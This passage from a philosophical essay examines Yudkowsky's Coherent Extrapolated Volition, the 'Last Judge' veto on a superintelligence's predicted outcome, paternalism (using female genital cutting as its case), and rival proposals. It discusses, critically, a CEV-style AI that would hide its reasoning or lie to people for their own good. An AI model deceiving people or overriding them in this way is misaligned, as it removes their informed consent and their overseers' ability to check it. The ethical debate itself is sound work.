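David Enoch raised this challenge to theories like Yudkowsky's in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Unless idealised attitudes track values that already exist, as a working watch tracks the time, it is hard to explain why they should count for more than a person's present ones. Enoch suspects that philosophers add idealisation mainly to avoid the embarrassing results of relying on actual desires. We would be doing the same if we idealised the mother's attitudes only because we expected that to make her give up cutting.

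Subjectivists, who think that value depends on people's attitudes, can answer by pointing to Fred's diamond. Correcting his mistake about the boxes serves a desire he already has, even if diamonds have no value apart from people's wanting them. David Sobel, the critic of informed-desire theories, defended subjectivism along similar lines in 2009. If what matters is people's attitudes to their options, it is best to consult their attitudes to the options as they really are.

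When people asked Yudkowsky why they should care about their extrapolated volitions at all, he replied that any other standard they proposed would also come from a human brain. Extrapolation starts from whatever made them propose it, including their moral arguments. He thinks this doesn't diminish morality, since a physical explanation of why someone says "be fair" doesn't make fairness less important. When he wonders what is right, all he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more and were more the person he wished to be, and "call it the right answer", although he can't yet say what that answer is.

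This is convincing for mistakes of fact. The mother wants a healthy daughter, so she already has reason to care how cutting affects a girl's health. It is less convincing when extrapolation changes what she cares about. Her loyalty to her people gives her no reason to defer to a version of herself who has lost that loyalty after fifty years of reflection. If she wishes she were wiser, that wish gives the later version some authority over her. But as Carlsmith would point out, she might become any of several different women, and the wish may not be enough to choose among them. If she has no such wish, Enoch's question remains unanswered in her case.

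Even a complete answer to Enoch might explain only why the mother should care what her wiser self would want. It wouldn't explain why that self should decide what happens to her daughter's body. When somebody asked Yudkowsky why he wanted to act on everyone's wishes, he said that implementing CEV was just his "attempt not to be a jerk". He was making a claim about how to use power fairly, not about moral truth, and people could accept it without thinking that the outcome must be right.

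### Can people refuse the result?

If CEV's result isn't automatically right, it seems that people should be able to inspect it and reject it. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Besides recoiling from interracial marriage, his American of 1800 who sees the year 2000 might be outraged that the federal government had forced its view of black people on every state, or simply bewildered by *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us too. For example, he suggests that future people might have abolished private property or even made rape legal.

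Treating these examples alike seems a mistake. We can imagine reasons for abolishing private property that we would accept. It is much harder to imagine a good reason for legalising rape. If the AI predicted that we would endorse doing so, the most likely explanation would be that something had gone wrong.

In Arbital's version of this problem, the ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the future it predicts, and are horrified that nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they overrule it, they lose the benefit of a procedure designed to correct their mistakes. If they refuse to look, they may miss a technical error that turns everyone into paperclips. Checking the result makes the system safer but also tempts the builders to change it.

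Yudkowsky's compromise is the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge looks at the predicted outcome and tells the AI only whether to go ahead or stop. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so the programmers learn nothing about what the judge saw. This prevents them from adjusting the design until they like the future it produces. A single yes or no carries one bit. The three attempts that Yudkowsky would allow give the programmers $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, of influence, and sixteen attempts would give them four.

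He doesn't think the judge's job would be easy. In one of his examples, the AI predicts a future in which infants never become ordinary adults. The judge sees weeping parents, reads wise philosophical arguments for letting the infants go their own way, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down.

How much should the judge's horror count? Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is faulty. If Yudkowsky is right that even a good future would horrify us somehow, the mere fact that the judge is horrified tells us nothing, and the chance of a fault stays at 20%. But suppose the judge sees people suffering and is still horrified after hearing the explanation. If this would happen in 10% of sound outcomes and 60% of faulty ones, the chance of a fault becomes

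$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%$$

The figures are invented, but they show why the judge should ask what is so horrible about a practice and whether it still seems horrible after an explanation. The American of 1800 who hated interracial marriage might have found, if he was honest, that he couldn't say whom it hurt, while a judge who saw girls in pain could. This test isn't neutral, however, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A Greek might insist that a young man who dies in bed has lost the best thing in life.

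Stopping the AI also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky says that if the programmers stop before the AI is irrevocably in motion, humanity will be no worse off than before. But nearly 900,000 people were enslaved in the United States in 1800, and a judge at the time who rejected a future without slavery because its marriages disgusted him would have left them all in bondage. It therefore matters a great deal who the judge is, and the organisers might have chosen a liberal-minded planter without thinking to ask one of his slaves.

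A judge with an off switch seems better than no judge, because people can try again after wrongly stopping the AI but may never recover from wrongly letting it proceed. This argument is weaker the more harm waiting does. It also depends on the judge tolerating a lot of strangeness and stopping the AI only for something that still looks terrible after a serious attempt to understand it.

### Overruling people for their own good

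So far the doctor has objected, but if CEV ended cutting, the mother would object. She might say that outsiders were once again telling her people how to live. In 1956 a council of Meru elders in Kenya, with support from British officials, banned the cutting of girls. The historian Lynn Thomas has described how some girls responded by cutting one another with razor blades and became known as *Ngaitana*, "I will circumcise myself".

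CEV differs importantly from colonial rule in that it extrapolates the officials' volition as well as the elders'. Western practices such as factory farming could be the first it rejects. But the mother would still have to live with conclusions she hasn't reached. Telling her that she would agree if she had done the fifty years of thinking may sound no better than telling her that she is ignorant.

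Yudkowsky wouldn't let people overrule a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he makes an exception for genies. Suppose Fred's wish will kill him, and the genie explains the danger but obeys when Fred angrily tells it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. This is persuasive when the wish is fatal and Fred doesn't understand it, but most customs aren't like that.

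He also doesn't want the AI to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he thinks people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for them. In this respect, the mother would be worse off than Fred, whose genie at least explained the danger. Nobody would have told her the argument, so she couldn't say she had heard it and still disagreed.

Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien "gift". He replied that CEV would give people a breathing space in which to grow up. Today's decisions would count for something, and as people became wiser, their votes would gradually replace the AI's predictions. This limits the AI's power, but the AI's model of people would determine when they were ready. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, wrote in 1859 that despotism was a legitimate way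 to govern "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them. The history of empire gives people good reason to distrust anyone who promises them self-government when they are ready.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when a practice affects only the adults who choose it. If CEV took away a grown woman's headscarf because she would eventually stop wanting it, she could fairly say that what she wears is her own business. The charge is much weaker when a mother wants her daughter cut, because the daughter hasn't agreed to it. Yudkowsky notes that society already treats parents and children as an exception to the rule against interfering. But the exception usually gives parents power over their children, so the mother could use it to defend her decision.

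### Bargains and fixed limits

Leibo and colleagues would avoid much of this trouble by giving up the search for a shared ideal. They worry that anyone who looks for one true set of human values will end up coercing the people who don't fit. They propose instead that AI systems should draw on detailed knowledge of the setting they work in and keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, that communities should be able to shape the systems they use, and that many overlapping authorities should share control.

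The proposal is about AI systems that work among people and doesn't address what a single superintelligence should want. Applied to contested practices, it would let people who will never agree about blasphemy share a country, as they often do now. Nobody would have to accept that a wiser version of themselves had already decided the matter. People could also notice a bad arrangement and renegotiate it, which is harder once a superintelligence has acted.

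But people can live together peacefully while harming others. American politicians made compromises over slavery in 1820 and 1850 that kept the country together for a while, but enslaved people had no say in them. A system designed to prevent conflict might also overlook practices that cause little of it because those affected, such as hens or babies, can't challenge them.

Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists who think anything goes. They say that communities should respect broader social constraints, and that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely shared rules, such as those against war crimes. One of their examples of order without agreement is the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States, where the government forced a community to give up a custom. They are surely right that this can happen without a shared philosophy. But somebody still has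 to decide which customs to overrule, and people who wanted only to avoid conflict wouldn't have chosen to overrule segregation.

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose fixed limits instead. They argue that AI should not simply reflect what people want, because many people want terrible things. They cite UNICEF's estimate that around 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, and a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual gay sex. They see no neutral option, because an AI must either support such practices where local opinion favours them or override that opinion.

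Their AI would try to solve people's problems competently, but could do so only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Cultures could differ on everything that respects these limits, but even a perfectly extrapolated wish couldn't override them. Their AI would not lie to people for their own good, whereas CEV would if idealised humanity approved of it.

The honesty rule would help the mother, because an AI that followed it couldn't end cutting by tricking her village into thinking the elders had abandoned the practice. Kazeev and Phan also count strategically incomplete statements as dishonest, so a CEV that withheld its reasons might break the rule too.

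However, the limits do little to rule out the practices themselves. Kazeev and Phan think their commitments would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence, but it isn't clear how. They choose accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness because people can check them against something other than public opinion, such as the facts or a plan's results. They say values such as gender roles have no such check. A family could therefore know all the medical facts, lie to nobody, and still have its daughter's genitals cut in a country that allows it. Slavery was lawful in South Carolina in 1860, and the courts enforced it fairly predictably. Kazeev and Phan say they don't defend every statute and that unjust laws raise a separate problem, but unjust laws were the main problem in the case of slavery.

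A limit that protected the girl would have to be more direct, such as a rule that nobody may injure a child without a medical reason. The doctor would want that rule whatever extrapolated humanity wanted. Yudkowsky would object, as he does to a bill of rights, that whoever writes such rules will get some of them wrong. He may well be right about a list of ten rules, but the doctor could reply that she is asking for only one, and that she is more certain of it than of any argument for letting extrapolated wishes overrule it. Someone who believed that God commands circumcision would claim the same certainty about the opposite rule.
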